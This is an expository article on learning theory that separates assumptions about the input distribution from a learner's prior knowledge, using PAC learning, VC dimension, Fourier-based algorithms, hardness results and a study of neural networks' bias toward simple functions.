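# Assumptions about the input distribution in learning theory, and how they differ from a learner's prior knowledge

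## The parts of a learning problem: inputs, target and learner

Learning theory is the branch of computer science and statistics that uses proofs to study what a program can infer from examples: how many examples and how much computation it needs, and how often the rule it learns will be wrong. Every such proof starts from assumptions about where the examples come from. Some theorems hold for any source of examples. Many others hold only when the inputs follow one particular probability distribution, usually the uniform distribution on bit strings or the Gaussian (the bell curve) on vectors of real numbers. Such an assumption describes the data and doesn't specify which rules the learner favours before it sees a label. The words "uniform" and "Gaussian" are used, however, to describe both distributions of data and learners' preferences.

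In the standard model, an input x is an object in some fixed representation, such as a string of n bits or a list of measurements. Inputs are drawn at random from a probability distribution D, called the input distribution. A rule f, called the target function, gives each input its correct label, which is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The learner is an algorithm that takes m pairs (x, f(x)) and outputs a rule h, called the hypothesis. It picks h from a hypothesis class H, a set of functions fixed before any data arrive. The learner has access to D and f only through the pairs.

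D does two jobs here. It supplies the examples, and it also sets the weight of each mistake, because the error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a fresh input from D:

err_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

The more often D produces an input, the more a mistake on it adds to a hypothesis's error, and mistakes on inputs that D never produces do not count. Calling a hypothesis 95 per cent accurate therefore means little without specifying the distribution.

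The input often does not determine the label. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of predicting sex from height. If 60 per cent of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, the best possible rule still errs on 40 per cent of people of that height. Theorists then use a joint distribution over inputs and labels, and D is its marginal distribution over inputs alone. They compare h with the best function in H instead of a perfect one, and call this the agnostic setting. The simpler case, in which some f in H labels everything correctly, is enough for what follows.

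### The PAC definition

A random sample can be unlucky, and a finite one leaves details out, so no learner can promise a perfect hypothesis every time. "Probably approximately correct" learning, PAC for short, allows for both with two numbers: ε, the error one is willing to accept, and δ, the probability one is willing to accept of missing even that. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the current textbook form. With its quantifiers in order, it amounts to this. A class H is PAC learnable if

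- there exist a learner A and a function m(ε, δ) such that,
- for every ε and δ between 0 and 1,
- for every input distribution D,
- and for every target f in H,
- A, on receiving at least m(ε, δ) independent examples from D with labels from f, outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis h with err_D(h) ≤ ε.

The learner and the sample size are fixed before D, so the same algorithm and number of examples must work for every distribution. This makes the guarantee distribution-free.

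A distributional assumption changes only the words "for every input distribution D". It may restrict D to a smaller family, such as all Gaussians, or fix a single D in advance, so that the algorithm and the sample size can both be made to fit it. In 1989, *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, distinguished a class that is "uniformly learnable under the distribution P" from one that is uniformly learnable without qualification, meaning that the same sample size works for all P. ("Uniformly" here means that one sample size covers all cases, not that the inputs are uniform.) Both notions leave the requirement on targets unchanged. A theorem for uniform inputs still has to cover the hardest f in H, and it does not assume that some targets are more likely than others.

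### A threshold on a line

Suppose the inputs are real numbers and the target classifies x as positive exactly when x ≥ θ, for some threshold θ that the learner has to find. H is the set of all such thresholds. The learner sets its threshold, θ̂, to the smallest positive example in the sample, or labels everything negative if the sample has no positive examples.

No positive example lies below θ, so θ̂ is never below θ, and the hypothesis is wrong only on inputs from θ up to, but not including, θ̂. Now move right from θ until the stretch of line behind you, end point included, first holds probability ε or more under D. Call that end point a. (If the whole line above θ holds less than ε, the error cannot exceed ε and there is nothing to prove.) Should even one of the m examples land between θ and a, that example is positive, θ̂ is at most a, and the error is at most ε. The learner can fail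 only when all m examples miss the stretch. One example misses it with probability at most 1 − ε. Since the examples are independent, all m miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no larger than e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = δ = 0.05 the formula comes to 59.9, so 60 examples are enough.

No step of the proof uses the shape of D. The point a depends on D, since it is close to θ where inputs are dense and far from θ where they are sparse, but a appears only in the proof and the learner never computes it. The stretch has probability at least ε by construction, whether D is uniform, Gaussian or a handful of isolated points. The proof also holds for any θ.

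Changing the learner changes the number of examples needed slightly. If the learner may put its threshold anywhere between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one, it can err on either side of θ. The proof then needs an example in a stretch on each side, and the requirement becomes ln(2/δ)/ε, or 74 examples.

Blumer and colleagues run the same argument in two dimensions. Their concept is "medium build", a rectangle of weights from 150 to 185 pounds and heights from 5'4" to 6'0", and their learner draws the tightest rectangle around the positive examples. Four strips, one inside each edge, replace the single stretch, and the sample size becomes (4/ε) ln(4/δ), or 351 for the same ε and δ. The bound is again the same for every distribution of height and weight, including those in which the two are correlated.

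### VC dimension and distribution-free sample complexity

Strip arguments work for rectangles, but it is not obvious that they work for circles or tilted lines. The general tool is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class H shatters a set of points if, for each way of labelling the points 0 or 1, some function in H produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if H shatters arbitrarily large sets. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label, but can never label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. The VC dimension is 2 for intervals on the line, 4 for axis-parallel rectangles in the plane, and n + 1 for half-spaces in n dimensions.

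Blumer and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases and a mild technical condition, a class is learnable in the distribution-free sense if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. When d is finite, any learner that picks a function in H consistent with its sample succeeds with

m = max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples, whatever D is. Sample complexity, the number of labelled examples needed for a given ε and δ, thus grows in proportion to d. The constants are loose. For thresholds at ε = δ = 0.05 the formula asks for 1,284 examples where the direct argument asked for 60. The lower bound in the same theorem is more telling in this case: no learner of any kind can guarantee success under every D with fewer than ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, which is 57. The distribution behind that bound has only two points, a common one on which two candidate targets agree and a rare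 one on which they differ. The simple threshold learner, which makes no use of D, is within a few examples of the best possible distribution-free guarantee.

When H has infinite VC dimension, the order of the quantifiers matters. Let the inputs be whole numbers and let H contain every possible labelling of them. A learner that memorises the labels it has seen will do well under any one D, given enough examples, because a finite set of numbers carries nearly all the probability. For ε = δ = 0.05, 51 examples suffice if D is uniform over ten numbers, but they leave almost everything unseen if D is uniform over a million. Each D has its own sufficient sample size, and no single size works for all of them. Sutherland makes the same point about the impossibility theorem for such classes: the hard distribution depends on the learner and on m, so a learner need not fail forever on any one distribution.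 In her notes, she calls the demand for a bound that works under every D extremely worst-case, and adds that recent research tends to be willing to assume something about D.

### Independence, a shared distribution, and a known form

People often say that a theorem "assumes a distribution" when they mean that the examples are independent, that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, or that this distribution has a particular form, such as the uniform. PAC learning does not make the last assumption. The threshold problem shows how each assumption can fail while the others hold. Suppose θ is 0.5 and D is uniform between 0 and 1.

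The first assumption to drop is independence. If the sample is one draw from D, copied sixty times, every example still has distribution D, but the learner has in effect seen only one number. It then misses the 5 per cent error target with probability 0.95, whereas the theorem's upper bound on that probability is 0.05.

In the next case, the examples are independent again, but training and test inputs have different distributions. Half of the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and half between 0.8 and 1, while test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. No positive training example lies below 0.8, so the learner mislabels everything from 0.5 to 0.8. Its test error is therefore at least 30 per cent however many training examples it gets, although its error on inputs from the training distribution is still within the theorem's bound.

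The form of D matters only when a learner or a proof relies on it. A learner built for uniform inputs could ignore the inputs and count labels. If a fraction p of the labels is positive, it sets its threshold at 1 − p. This works under the uniform distribution, given enough examples. Suppose instead that 40 per cent of inputs fall between 0.45 and 0.5 and the rest above 0.5, with independent examples and the same distribution at test time. The label-counter's threshold then settles near 0.4, so it mislabels every negative input, an error of 40 per cent. The smallest-positive learner's guarantee still holds with 60 examples.

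von Luxburg and Schölkopf list these premises separately and give cases for them. A large collection of digits in many people's handwriting is a reasonable approximation to independent sampling. Drug discovery is not, because chemists choose by hand which compounds to test in the laboratory. (Hand-picking arguably breaks the shared distribution as well, since the tested compounds need not resemble those to which anyone later applies the rule.) Time series, and the situation that goes by the name of covariate shift, in which test inputs follow a different distribution from training inputs, violate the premise that D stays fixed.

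Independence between examples also differs from independence within an example. Under the uniform distribution on n-bit strings, the bits of each string are independent of one another, which is a strong assumption about the distribution's form. PAC learning requires only that the strings are independent of one another.

### The 1984 model and the textbook definition

Sutherland, as is usual, credits the PAC definition to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), but the model in that paper treats the distribution somewhat differently. Valiant's learner calls a routine, EXAMPLES, that returns only positive examples of the concept, with frequencies "determined arbitrarily by nature". It may also submit an input to a second routine, ORACLE, and learn whether that input is positive. The output must never label a negative input positive, but it may miss up to 1/h of the positives, weighted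 by their probability. The learner may fail to meet this limit with probability at most 1/h, so the same number h sets both tolerances. Valiant places no further restriction on the distribution and expressly declines to assume that the variables describing an input are independent, since some may be functions of others.

So the 1984 guarantee was already distribution-free, but only over distributions supported on the positive examples. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) argues that this restriction, the ban on false positives and the use of queries make Valiant's model different from PAC, and shows that fewer classes are learnable in it. One example is a class of VC dimension 1 that contains the function labeling everything positive and every function labeling exactly one input negative. A PAC learner can answer "everything is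 positive" until it sees a negative example, which identifies the target. Under the 1984 rules the learner never receives a negative example, so it would have to find the one excluded point among 2^n strings by querying them one at a time. The paper leaves out Valiant's requirements that the learner run in polynomial time and output a member of the class, so it compares the models by the number of examples and queries they need.

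Valiant had suggested a way to address this difference, remarking that a version allowing errors on both positives and negatives would need a second distribution, over the negatives. Blumer and colleagues report that a later model with separate distributions for positives and negatives makes essentially the same classes learnable in polynomial time as the model with a single D.

The two definitions differ in how far D and f can vary separately. In the textbook definition, any D may accompany any f, so the target can change while D stays the same. In the 1984 model, a new target may make some of D's inputs negative, and the pair is then no longer admissible. The smallest-positive learner satisfies both definitions because it uses only positive examples and never places its threshold too low. The table keeps D and f separate, as in the textbook definition, and uses the threshold problem as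 its example.

| Question | Object | In the threshold problem | A premise about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do inputs come from? | Input distribution D | Any distribution on the line | "D is uniform between 0 and 1" |
| What labels them? | Target function f | Positive exactly when x ≥ θ | "f is a threshold" |
| What does the learner favour? | Prior knowledge, including the choice of H | Thresholds only, and among those that fit, the one at the smallest positive example | "Low cut-offs get more weight than high ones" |

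## Why analyses assume uniform or Gaussian inputs

Many theorems fix the input distribution D mainly because of running time. A class H with finite VC dimension is learnable under every D, but this result only bounds the number of examples needed. It assumes the learner can find a function in H that fits its sample, however long the search takes. This search is trivial for thresholds on a line, but for classes only a little richer, nobody has found an algorithm that completes it in reasonable time under every D, and there is good evidence that none exists.

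### Simple classes that are hard to learn under every distribution

Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n. In the bounds below, O(·) hides constant factors, and Õ(·) also hides logarithmic factors.

A halfspace labels an input x positive if w·x > t, for some vector w and number t, and negative otherwise. If some halfspace fits all the labels, a learner can find a good one efficiently under any D. Suppose instead that an adversary corrupts some labels, so that even the best halfspace errs on a fraction opt of the inputs, and the learner must come within ε of opt. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) shows that no polynomial-time learner can then do noticeably better than guessing under every D, assuming the hardness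 of certain problems about high-dimensional grids of points, on which much of modern cryptography relies. This holds even when opt shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, and even if the learner may output a rule that is not a halfspace. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) adds that decades of research have produced no distribution-free algorithm for this task that is substantially faster than exponential (running time 2^o(n)).

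In Tiegel's construction, all the difficulty comes from D. The construction starts with points y in a small number of dimensions and a hidden direction. Positive points lie in thin, evenly spaced slabs perpendicular to that direction, and negative points lie in slabs halfway between them. Without knowing the direction, either set looks like an ordinary Gaussian cloud to a learner. No halfspace separates alternating slabs, but the sign of a polynomial in y of high enough degree does, apart from a tiny fraction of points. Tiegel then replaces each point with the list of all its monomials (y₁, y₁², y₁y₂ and so on) up to that degree. The sign of the polynomial is a halfspace over these monomials, so the target remains simple, while D produces inputs whose many features are all functions of the same few numbers. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*,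 describe this as the general pattern of such results, in which a known hard problem is encoded in D and the complexity of the distribution offsets the simplicity of the class.

The other standard example is the class of DNF formulas. These are ORs of ANDs, such as "(x₁ and x₄) or (not x₂ and x₃ and x₇)", and each AND is called a term. Valiant's 1984 paper gave an efficient learner for formulas with a constant number of terms. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) shows that efficient distribution-free learning is impossible once the number of terms grows faster than log n, assuming it is hard to certify random logical formulas as unsatisfiable. In outline, each input encodes one logical constraint, and the target evaluates that constraint under a hidden assignment of truth values. A list of constraints then becomes a sample, and if the list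 is satisfiable, some function in the class fits the sample. An efficient learner would do well on such samples and badly on random ones, so its performance would distinguish the two. The fastest known distribution-free algorithm for DNF, which *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) credits to Klivans and Servedio, takes time 2^Õ(n^(1/3)).

### What becomes possible when D is fixed

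A DNF formula is much easier to learn under the uniform distribution on n-bit strings, because its long terms are rarely true. A term with w literals is true on one input in 2^w. Suppose the formula has 100 terms and the learner may err on 5 per cent of inputs. Each term with twelve or more literals is true on at most one input in 4,096, so all such terms together cover less than 2.5 per cent of inputs, and the learner can ignore them. It lists every possible shorter term, removes each one that is true on some negative example, and outputs the OR of the rest. The formula's own short terms always remain, since they are never true on a negative example, and with enough examples the other remaining terms add little error.

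For s terms and error ε this takes time n^O(log(s/ε)), which theorists call quasi-polynomial. Verbeurgt obtained a running time of this order for uniform inputs in 1990. It is a large improvement in theory but still far from practical, because with 100 variables there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ terms of eleven literals or fewer. The argument also fails if D favours inputs that make some long term true, because the learner has discarded a term that matters.

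In the 1990s, Jackson showed how to learn DNF formulas in polynomial time under uniform inputs, but his algorithm also needs queries, in which it chooses inputs and receives their labels. Kalai, Samorodnitsky and Teng (2009), in *Learning and smoothed analysis*, removed the need for queries by assuming instead that the bits are independent and that their biases have been slightly perturbed at random. The problem remained hard with exactly uniform inputs and only random examples. *Learning Random DNF Formulas* (2006) says that worst-case versions of several DNF learning problems had been open for a decade or more.

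Rubinfeld and Vasilyan report that an algorithm by Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio (2008), with a later improvement to its analysis, learns halfspaces with adversarial label noise in time n^Õ(1/ε²) under uniform or Gaussian inputs. This is polynomial in n for any fixed ε, but the exponent is already on the order of 100 for ε = 0.1. Under Gaussian inputs, a learner can achieve error within a constant factor of opt, the lowest error of any halfspace, in polynomial time.

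The table compares these results and adds two more classes. Constant-depth circuits are networks of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, and DNF formulas are the two-layer case. Assuming a distribution sometimes reduces the number of examples needed as well as the running time, as it does for convex sets. If D places its inputs on a circle, a convex set can pick out any subset of them, so the VC dimension is infinite and no sample size works for every D.

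| Class | Every input distribution | Uniform or Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, adversarial label noise | No 2^o(n) algorithm known | n^Õ(1/ε²) |
| DNF formulas with s terms, no noise | 2^Õ(n^(1/3)), for s polynomial in n | n^O(log(s/ε)) from random examples; polynomial with queries |
| Constant-depth circuits, no noise | At least as hard as DNF formulas | n raised to a power of log n |
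| Convex sets, adversarial label noise | No finite sample suffices | n^Õ(√n/ε⁴) |

### Parities and the Fourier expansion

The technique behind the circuit result works for many classes and depends on a property of the uniform distribution. From here on, bits and labels take the values +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. For a subset S of the n positions, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the bits of x at the positions in S. The parity of the empty set is the constant 1.

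Multiply two parities and average the result over uniform inputs. Any bit that appears in both contributes its square, which is 1, so the product is itself a parity, over the bits that appear in exactly one of the two sets. If the sets differ, at least one bit remains. Since the bits are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and each average is 0. So

E[χ_S(x) χ_T(x)] = 1 if S = T, and 0 otherwise.

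Functions with this property are orthonormal: they behave like perpendicular axes of length 1. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, calls it the crucial fact underlying all analysis of such functions. There are 2^n parities and 2^n inputs, so the parities supply exactly enough axes to describe any function on n-bit strings. Every f has a unique Fourier expansion

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x), with f̂(S) = E[f(x) χ_S(x)].

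The second formula makes the expansion useful for learning because it expresses the coefficient f̂(S) as an average over random labelled inputs. A learner can estimate this average by the mean of f(x)χ_S(x) over its sample, and can do so for one S without estimating the other coefficients. Orthonormality also gives Parseval's identity, E[f(x)²] = Σ_S f̂(S)². If f takes values ±1, the squared coefficients sum to 1, and one can measure how much of this weight lies on small or large sets.

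### The low-degree algorithm

Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, turned these formulas into a learning algorithm:

1. Choose a degree k.
2. Draw m uniform inputs with their labels.
3. For every set S of at most k positions, compute a_S, the sample mean of f(x)χ_S(x).
4. Form the polynomial g(x) = Σ a_S χ_S(x) over those sets.
5. Predict the sign of g(x).

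With n = 100, there are 5,051 sets to go through for k = 2 and 166,751 for k = 3. The number grows like n^k.

The proof bounds the error rate by the average of (f − g)², since f and g differ by at least 1 wherever the sign of g is wrong. By Parseval's identity, this average is the sum of the squared differences between the coefficients of f and g. The sum combines the squared errors in the estimated coefficients with the weight of f on sets larger than k, which g leaves out. About n^k/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to make the first part small. The second part depends only on f. If at most ε/2 of the weight of every f in the class lies above degree k, the algorithm learns the class in time polynomial in n^k and 1/ε.

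The algorithm's running time therefore depends on how much of the function's weight lies on large sets. It is n^O(log(s/ε)) for decision trees with s leaves and n^O(√n/ε) for monotone functions, whose value never falls when a bit rises from −1 to +1. For a circuit with M gates and depth d, Linial and colleagues prove that the weight above degree t is at most 2M · 2^(−t^(1/d)/20). They start from Håstad's earlier result that fixing most of the input bits at random almost always turns a shallow circuit into a function of low degree. Fixing some bits uniformly at random and then drawing the others uniformly gives a uniform input, so they can average the weights of the resulting functions to bound the original weights. The proof uses the uniform distribution in this step as well as in the coefficient formula.

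The bound is useful only for very large inputs. For 100 gates, depth 2 and a weight of 0.05, it gives a degree of about 57,000, so it is trivial for inputs with fewer bits than that. Linial and colleagues note that their algorithm is not distribution-free, because it takes more than polynomial time and learns circuits only under uniform inputs.

A function may also have large coefficients on a few large sets, which the low-degree algorithm misses. A learner that can make queries can find them with the Goldreich-Levin method. It puts all 2^n sets into one bucket, splits the bucket in two, estimates the total weight in each half, discards any half whose weight is too small, and repeats. The search stays short because the weights add up to 1, by Parseval's identity, so at most 4/τ² buckets can be active at any time if the learner is looking for coefficients of size τ. The estimates require labels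 for pairs of inputs that agree on some bits and differ on others, which random examples almost never supply.

### Three-bit majority, with independent and with duplicated bits

Let f be the majority of three bits. Its Fourier expansion is

f = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2 − x₁x₂x₃/2.

The bit x₁ agrees with the majority on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so the first coefficient, which is the average of f(x)x₁, is 6/8 − 2/8 = 1/2. With k = 1 and enough examples, the low-degree algorithm outputs g = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2. Since g omits one coefficient of size 1/2, its squared error is 1/4, and by the proof, the error rate is at most 25 per cent. The actual error rate is 0, because the sign of the sum of three bits is their majority.

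We now change only D, so that x₂ always equals x₁, while x₁ and x₃ remain independent and unbiased. Two of the three bits now always agree, so f(x) = x₁ on every input that D produces. The table gives the averages that the algorithm computes in each case.

| Parity | Average of f(x)χ_S(x), uniform inputs | Average when x₂ = x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1/2 | 0 |
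| x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | −1/2 | 0 |

The algorithm outputs x₁ + x₂ = 2x₁, but the correct answer is x₁. Its squared error is 1, the same as if it had always predicted 0. Neither more examples nor a higher degree helps. Even with k = 3, which recovers f exactly under uniform inputs, the output is still 2x₁. Each average correctly measures how well one parity agrees with f, but x₁ and x₂ are no longer orthogonal, so the algorithm counts the same agreement twice. The squared averages add up to 2 instead of 1, so Parseval's identity no longer holds.

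The sign of 2x₁ is still right, so the predictions in this case are perfect, but only by luck. The algorithm makes errors on the simpler target f = x₁ if x₂, x₃ and x₄ are three copies of a bit that agrees with x₁ three times out of four. The averages are 1 for x₁ and 1/2 for each copy, so with k = 1 the algorithm gets x₁ + (x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2. When the copies disagree with x₁, their combined weight of 3/2 exceeds its weight of 1, and the prediction is wrong. The error rate is 25 per cent, although the same algorithm learns this target perfectly from uniform inputs.

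A learner can avoid the double counting by choosing all the coefficients together to minimise the squared error on the sample. It then finds (x₁ + x₂)/2 or some other combination equal to x₁, and the error is 0. The halfspace algorithm of Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio also chooses its coefficients together. It fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels by minimising the average absolute error, and then applies a threshold. The algorithm can run without orthogonal parities, but it still needs some low-degree polynomial to come close to the target under D. The proof that such a polynomial exists uses an assumption about D.

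### Hermite polynomials and rotational symmetry

For inputs that are real numbers, the standard Gaussian distribution takes the place of the uniform one, and Hermite polynomials take the place of parities. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) lists the first four in one variable:

h₀ = 1, h₁ = x, h₂ = (x² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (x³ − 3x)/√6.

The normalized Hermite polynomials, one for each degree, are orthonormal when x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. With n independent coordinates, the products of one such polynomial per coordinate are orthonormal too. Any function f with a finite mean square then has an expansion in these products, and the coefficient of each product h is the average E[f(x)h(x)]. Parseval's identity holds as it does for uniform inputs, and the low-degree algorithm carries over with few changes. These expansions are still in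 use, and *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) opens its technical part with them.

Orthogonality here depends on the exact shape of the Gaussian, not just its mean and variance. The average of h₁h₃ is (E[x⁴] − 3E[x²])/√6. For a standard Gaussian, E[x⁴] = 3 and E[x²] = 1, so the average is 0. If x is instead uniform between −√3 and √3, its mean is still 0 and its variance still 1, but E[x⁴] = 1.8, so the average is about −0.49.

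The Gaussian distribution is also rotationally symmetric, unlike the distribution of uniform bits. The density of n independent standard Gaussians at x depends only on the length of x, so rotating all the inputs about the origin leaves their distribution unchanged. For any unit vector u, the projection u·x is therefore a standard Gaussian. With uniform bits, the distribution of the projection depends on the direction. Projecting them on a single coordinate gives only the values +1 and −1, while projecting them on the long diagonal of the cube gives something close to a bell curve.

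The Gaussian's rotational symmetry simplifies many proofs. Suppose a target depends on the input only through one unknown direction u, so that f(x) = q(u·x). This is called a single-index model. Rotating the axes so that u is the first axis reduces f to a function of one variable. For the halfspace sign(x₁), the degree-1 part of the Hermite expansion has 2/π of the weight, or 64 per cent, and the degree-3 part has another 11 per cent. Rotation does not move weight between degrees, so these figures hold for every halfspace through the origin, in any number of dimensions.

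Rotational symmetry also makes the error rate proportional to the angle between the learned halfspace and the true one. Two halfspaces through the origin whose normal vectors differ by an angle θ disagree on a double wedge, which has probability θ/π because every direction in the plane containing those vectors is equally likely. A learner that is 18 degrees off therefore misclassifies 10 per cent of inputs. Under another D, the same learner's error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on how much of the probability lies in the wedge.

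Proofs of the same theorem can depend on the Gaussian assumption to different degrees. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan compare three proofs that low-degree polynomials approximate halfspaces under Gaussian inputs. Two use Hermite polynomials and seem tied to the exact Gaussian. The third uses a polynomial that fits the halfspace well on inputs of moderate size, and relies on very large inputs being rare. As part of a method for testing the Gaussian assumption, they adapt this proof to distributions that resemble a Gaussian only in their low-degree moments.

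### Why hardness results also use simple distributions

Assuming Gaussian inputs makes a result about a learning algorithm weaker but an impossibility result stronger. To prove that no efficient learner succeeds under every D, it is enough to find some distributions on which learners fail, and these can be as contrived as Tiegel's lists of monomials. Someone whose data look nothing like that may reasonably disregard the result. A proof that the class is hard under Gaussian inputs also rules out efficient algorithms designed specifically for them, so assuming even this simple distribution is not enough to make the class efficiently learnable.

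Tiegel proves that learning halfspaces with adversarial noise is hard both under Gaussian inputs and under a contrived D. Under Gaussian inputs, getting within ε of opt, the error of the best halfspace, takes time roughly n^(1/ε²), which nearly matches the running time of the algorithm of Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio. The Gaussian is much tamer than the contrived D, but the hardness result is also weaker, since it rules out only high accuracy, while the result for the contrived D rules out even a slight improvement on guessing.

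Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, simplify the class as well as the distribution. They consider only halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. Their proof compares two sources of Gaussian inputs. In one, the labels are coin flips, so no rule has an error below 1/2. In the other, the labels alternate periodically along a secret direction, and the halfspace facing in that direction has an error slightly below 1/2. A learner whose error exceeded opt by less than this gap could distinguish the two sources, which would break a standard cryptographic assumption. If that assumption holds, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below opt + 1/(log n)^(1/2+c), for any c > 0.

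Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of parities, which are hard to learn even from uniformly random bits if labels may be corrupted. Parities are also a standard hard case for gradient-based training.

A theorem showing that learning is hard under Gaussian inputs does not show that it is hard under any other particular distribution. For example, if D places all its inputs on a single line, a halfspace becomes a threshold on that line, and a learner can try every cut point, even with noise.

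Blanc, Koch and colleagues argue in *Samplability Makes Learning Easier* that distribution-free lower bounds can be too pessimistic, because the contrived distributions behind them may be infeasible to generate. They construct a class that needs exponentially many examples under the usual definition of learning, which allows any input distribution, but is learnable in polynomial time if the inputs must come from an efficient process.

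### The missing correlations

Real inputs do not follow these distributions. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, while a picture with uniformly random pixels looks like television static. Blanc, Lange and colleagues, who work on uniform-distribution learning themselves, acknowledge that much of the richness of real data comes from correlations among features, and that assuming independence departs from Valiant's purpose for the model. The copied bit in the altered majority example is a small case of the dependence that Valiant chose to allow.

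Guarantees for uniform inputs need not weaken gradually as D moves away from uniform, which makes the objection more serious. For uniform inputs, an algorithm can learn monotone functions with adversarial label noise in time 2^Õ(√n/ε²). Rubinfeld and Vasilyan show that learning the same class takes time 2^Ω(n) if the learner must also handle inputs that come extremely close to having every group of n^0.99 bits independent and unbiased. Such inputs would pass for uniform in any check of a few features at a time.

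The usual defense of the assumption is that it gives analysts a first case they can solve, and that the methods also work for other distributions. Some methods do. Fourier-based learners for uniform bits all have counterparts for independent bits with unequal biases. Blanc and colleagues (2025) also convert an efficient learner for uniform inputs into one for any distribution D that splits into uniform pieces when d well-chosen bits are fixed, with a running time that grows as n^O(d). The majority example with x₂ = x₁ splits this way with d = 2, since fixing x₁ and x₂ leaves x₃ uniform. Photographs do not split this way for small d, because fixing a handful of pixels leaves the others as correlated as before. As d approaches n, the running time becomes exponential again.

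## What a learner's prior knowledge is, and what happens when it is wrong

More than one hypothesis fits any finite sample. For example, many thresholds fit the same sixty labelled numbers, and so do countless other kinds of rules. A learner's prior knowledge is whatever makes it favour some of these rules before it sees labelled data. It is called knowledge even though the preference may be mistaken, or an accident of how someone wrote the program.

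### The forms it takes

The crudest form of prior knowledge is a restricted hypothesis class. A learner that considers only thresholds will never output an interval, whatever the data. A learner that considers only parities on seven-bit inputs chooses among just 128 of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible Boolean functions.

A learner can express prior knowledge less strictly by keeping every hypothesis and giving each hypothesis h a weight P(h), where the weights add up to at most 1. It then needs more evidence before it chooses a hypothesis with little weight. Theorists call P a prior. One common method bases the weights on description length. It writes each hypothesis in a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and gives a hypothesis with a k-bit codeword the weight 2^(−k). The choice of code therefore determines which hypotheses have short codewords and get more weight.

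Designers can also build in a symmetry if they believe that some change to the input never changes the label. If the order of seven bits is irrelevant, the label depends only on how many of them are +1. There are eight possible counts, so 2⁸ = 256 functions remain. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position, so they respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. The design principle stated in the 1989 paper that introduced them for handwritten digits was to cut free parameters as far as possible without losing too much computational power (quoted in Sterkenburg 2026, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*). f and D need not have the same symmetries. The order of the bits can be irrelevant to the label even if D produces only strings that begin with +1, and rotationally symmetric Gaussian inputs can have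 labels that depend on a single direction.

Some of a learner's preferences are implicit. A neural network computes its output from many adjustable numbers called parameters. The designer chooses an architecture (the layers and their connections), draws the starting parameters at random, and then runs gradient descent, which changes them in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. These choices, and any earlier training on other data, make some functions easier to reach than others.

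### Measuring the prior of a neural network

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured such preferences directly. They defined P(f) as the probability that an untrained network with random parameters computes the function f. Their network had ten layers of 40 units and took seven-bit inputs, so each function is a list of 128 labels. They drew the parameters 10⁸ times and recorded the function each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a standard compression method (Lempel-Ziv) can shorten its list of labels. The measurement covers all 128 inputs alike and involves no input distribution.

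P(f) fell roughly exponentially as K rose. The steepness depended on σ, the spread of the random parameters: the preference for simple functions was strong at σ = 1 and weaker at σ = 8. Even at σ = 8, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. (That still makes each of them a 3-in-10¹⁴ event, far too rare to turn up in 10⁸ draws, so the figure cannot be a direct count.)

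A factor of 10²⁵ is large, but the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. At σ = 1, the probability of each function falls with K at a rate that almost exactly cancels this growth, so a random network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another. At σ = 8, the number of functions grows faster than the probability of each one falls, so nearly every random network computes a complex function.

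The difference carried over to training. Mingard and colleagues trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors on them, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a sample, and picking one uniformly at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs. On simple targets, the σ = 1 network made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 network, which tended to learn functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. Each comparison used the same inputs and targets for both networks, so the difference in their errors came from the learner's preferences.

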